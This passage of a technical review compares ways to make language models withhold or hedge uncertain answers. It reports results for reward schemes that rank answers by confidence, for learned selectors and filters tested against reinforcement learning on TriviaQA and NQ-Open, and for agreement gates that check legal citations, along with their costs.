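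Good calibration may not help much in choosing which answers to show. In *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction*, Luo, Wu and colleagues (2026) instead reward models for ranking right answers above wrong ones. They pool many sampled answers and sort them by stated confidence. A right answer earns a weight that grows with its confidence rank, and a wrong answer loses the same amount. In a pool of four, the weights are 0.25, 0.58, 1.08 and 2.08, so the penalty for a wrong answer is about eight times as large at the most confident rank as at the least confident.

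After training on HotpotQA, the ranking method had a calibration error of 0.24, compared with 0.05 for RLCR. But when each model answered only the 10% of familiar questions it was most confident about, the ranking method got 66.0% right and RLCR got 53.5%. On medical exam questions, the researchers chose a cut-off meant to give 75% accuracy. The ranking method reached 78.9% but answered only 3% of the test questions, or about 38. RLCR answered 1.4% and got 72.2% of them right. Both methods would have left nearly every question to a person, and they answered too few to show which is more accurate.

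### Leaving the model alone and filtering its answers

In October 2026, Terven and colleagues compared training with filtering on the same model, Qwen3-14B. They trained it using reinforcement learning with the scoring rule described earlier, in four versions with three runs each. For filtering, the original model answered every question, and a program released an answer only if its estimated chance of being right exceeded the required threshold. One filter used the original model's own probability that its answer was true. Another used a learned selector, a copy of Qwen3-14B fine-tuned on 8,000 graded answers to 2,000 TriviaQA questions. They rescaled both filters' estimates using 500 more questions.

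The table averages results at thresholds of 65% and 85%. The score is the average number of points per question under the scoring rule.

| Method | TriviaQA: answered | Wrong, of those answered | Score | NQ-Open: answered | Wrong, of those answered | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, told the threshold | 79.4% | 42.9% | −0.141 | 57.1% | 74.1% | −0.279 |
| Best reinforcement learning version | 27.6% | 22.1% | +0.009 | 10.0% | 48.5% | −0.023 |
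| Filter using the model's own estimate | 20.2% | 23.0% | +0.024 | 10.7% | 63.6% | −0.031 |
| Filter using the learned selector | 30.9% | 14.5% | +0.042 | 9.5% | 43.0% | −0.012 |
| Never answering | 0% | – | 0 | 0% | – | 0 |

On TriviaQA, the learned selector released more answers than the other filter, and a smaller share of them were wrong. It scored higher in all three runs. The reinforcement learning results varied so much between runs that it is unclear whether any of the study's changes to the training helped. The study also did not formally test the selector against reinforcement learning.

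Every method did worse on NQ-Open than a system that never answers, partly because the grading was strict. A person reviewed 62 answers that the grading program had marked wrong and found that 40 were right. These answers weren't chosen to represent the whole test, but correcting their grades raised the selector's score to −0.004.

The filter was also easier to make more cautious. When the threshold rose from 65% to 85%, the share of TriviaQA questions answered fell by only 2 percentage points for the best reinforcement learning version, but from about 41% to 21% for the filter. The scoring rule partly explains this. If every sampled reply to a question is an answer, a higher threshold lowers all their scores equally, and because training compares the replies with one another, the model learns nothing from the change. Each reinforcement learning run also used only 504 questions, so the study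 is weak evidence against better-resourced training such as TruthRL.

An outside predictor should also be compared with signals already available. When Kirin released only the 70% of answers that a probe ranked highest, 92.6% of them were right, compared with 88.4% when it ranked answers by surface features. But another of Kirin's probes, which reads only the reasoning before the answer, added nothing measurable to a baseline that included how many of the model's other samples agreed with the answer.

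### A second model with a veto

*Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, October 2026) tested filters on questions about legal citations. For each question, the model reads a passage from a US court opinion that cites a case, then picks which of five statements describes what the cited court decided. Demir added a "none of these" option to all 5,314 questions and replaced the correct statement with a similar but wrong one in 1,670 of them. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash still picked a wrong statement in 37.8% of those 1,670.

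The filters use *decision models*, which are language models that return a probability for each option instead of writing text. Under a veto, the system accepts Gemini's answer unless the decision model gives "none" too high a probability. Under an agreement gate, it accepts the answer only if both models choose the same option, and sends every other item to a person.

The agreement gate has the best-documented gain. On 3,720 items, Gemini alone gave a wrong citation 18.4% of the time. Requiring agreement from Perplexity's pplx-decider cut this to 9.4% and added about 1% to the cost. Unnecessary reviews, where the correct statement was among the options, rose from 3.0% to 12.7%. By these figures, the gate is worthwhile if a wrong citation is more than about 1.1 times as bad as an unnecessary review. If a wrong citation is ten times as bad, the best policy for most pairs of models sends over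 half the items to a person, and wrong citations fall to about 2% or less.

On its own, pplx-decider picked a statement in 56.5% of the altered items, so it was worse than Gemini at detecting that the right one was missing. A checker can therefore help even when it is weaker than the model it checks, as long as the two make different mistakes. Unlike a competence predictor, pplx-decider answers the question itself instead of estimating whether Gemini can answer it correctly.

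Demir also trained Qwen3-8B to reproduce the probabilities of another decision model, Jev, without any graded answers. The copy matched Jev's accuracy (63.8% against 63.9%), but like Jev it chose "none" too often. It did so on 24.6% of the items that had a right answer, compared with 7.2% for a version trained on graded answers. Training a model to reproduce an outside predictor's judgements can therefore reproduce the predictor's mistakes too.

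### What a label can do and what a filter can do

A label can shape an answer because the model receives it before it finishes writing. Suppose a user asks when the Golden Gate Bridge opened and the label indicates that the model probably does not know. The model can hedge ("1937, I think"), give a less precise answer ("the 1930s") or write a search query. A filter can only release or withhold the finished answer. A separate program can also start a search, as in *KBM*, but it cannot make the model replace a doubtful date with a decade. Training can also increase the number of correct answers, which a filter given only one answer per question cannot do. With search results available, TruthRL raised Llama's accuracy on its main test set from 48.8% to 56.6%.

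A filter has an advantage over a label because it doesn't depend on how the model responds. If developers block every answer that scores below 0.65, users never see those answers. A label can't guarantee this, because some models follow signals blindly and others ignore them. A filter can also score the finished answer, while a label issued before the model writes can be based only on the question.

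Developers can use both a label to shape the answer and a filter to check it. They would need to calibrate the filter on answers written with labels, because a label can make an answer less specific, and "the 1930s" is more likely to be right than "1937".

### Cost, upkeep and the missing comparisons

Self-assessment needs no second model, and the model's judgement can change as it learns. *Beyond Binary Rewards* suggests that RLCR may cope better with unfamiliar questions partly because the model's confidence had to adapt as the model improved during training. But the quality of self-assessment is hard to predict. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) found that a model's ability to check its own answers depends on its family and training as well as its size. *Do I Really Know?* (2026) found that smaller Qwen and Llama models often failed to judge whether their own sampled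 answers agreed. Training them to check consistency beforehand worked better and avoided repeated sampling when the models were used.

Developers can audit an outside predictor separately and adjust it more easily. To make their model more cautious, Wei and colleagues had to retrain it with a reward of 0.5 for refusing instead of 0. Refusals rose from 24.0% to 33.7%, and wrong answers fell from 19.4% to 15.8%. With a filter, developers would change only the cut-off. The same is true of confidence tokens, which also produce a score. *You Only Pass Once* (2026) describes the drawback of fixing the decision during training. Its abstention-trained probe ranked questions well on an unfamiliar dataset, with an AUROC of 0.93, but the threshold it used to decide when to abstain was uncalibrated and fixed in its weights.

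Luo and colleagues gave every method the same training settings and the same budget in use, but all their main methods rely on the model's stated confidence. Comparisons between self-assessment and outside predictors have not been run at equal cost:

- **Reinforcement learning against a selector.** Terven and colleagues spent 23.7 hours on twelve reinforcement learning runs and 1.9 hours on three selectors. Preparing the shared answers took another 1.8 hours, so one selector built from scratch would take about as long as one reinforcement learning run. But the selector learned from 2,000 questions and each reinforcement learning run from 504, and the selector adds a scoring step to every answer in use.
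- **RLCR against a classifier.** The classifier requires a second large model. RLCR requires longer replies, with an average of 249 tokens on HotpotQA compared with 92 for the model trained only for accuracy. Without the written analysis, RLCR needed 113 tokens, but its calibration error rose from 0.03 to 0.09.
- **R-Tuning against filtering by agreement.** The filter needed ten answers to every test question, while the trained model expressed its doubt without repeated sampling.

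No one has compared putting a label in the model's prompt with filtering its answers. Terven and colleagues had a selector with an AUROC of 0.852 on TriviaQA, but they used its score only to release or withhold answers and never put it in Qwen's prompt.
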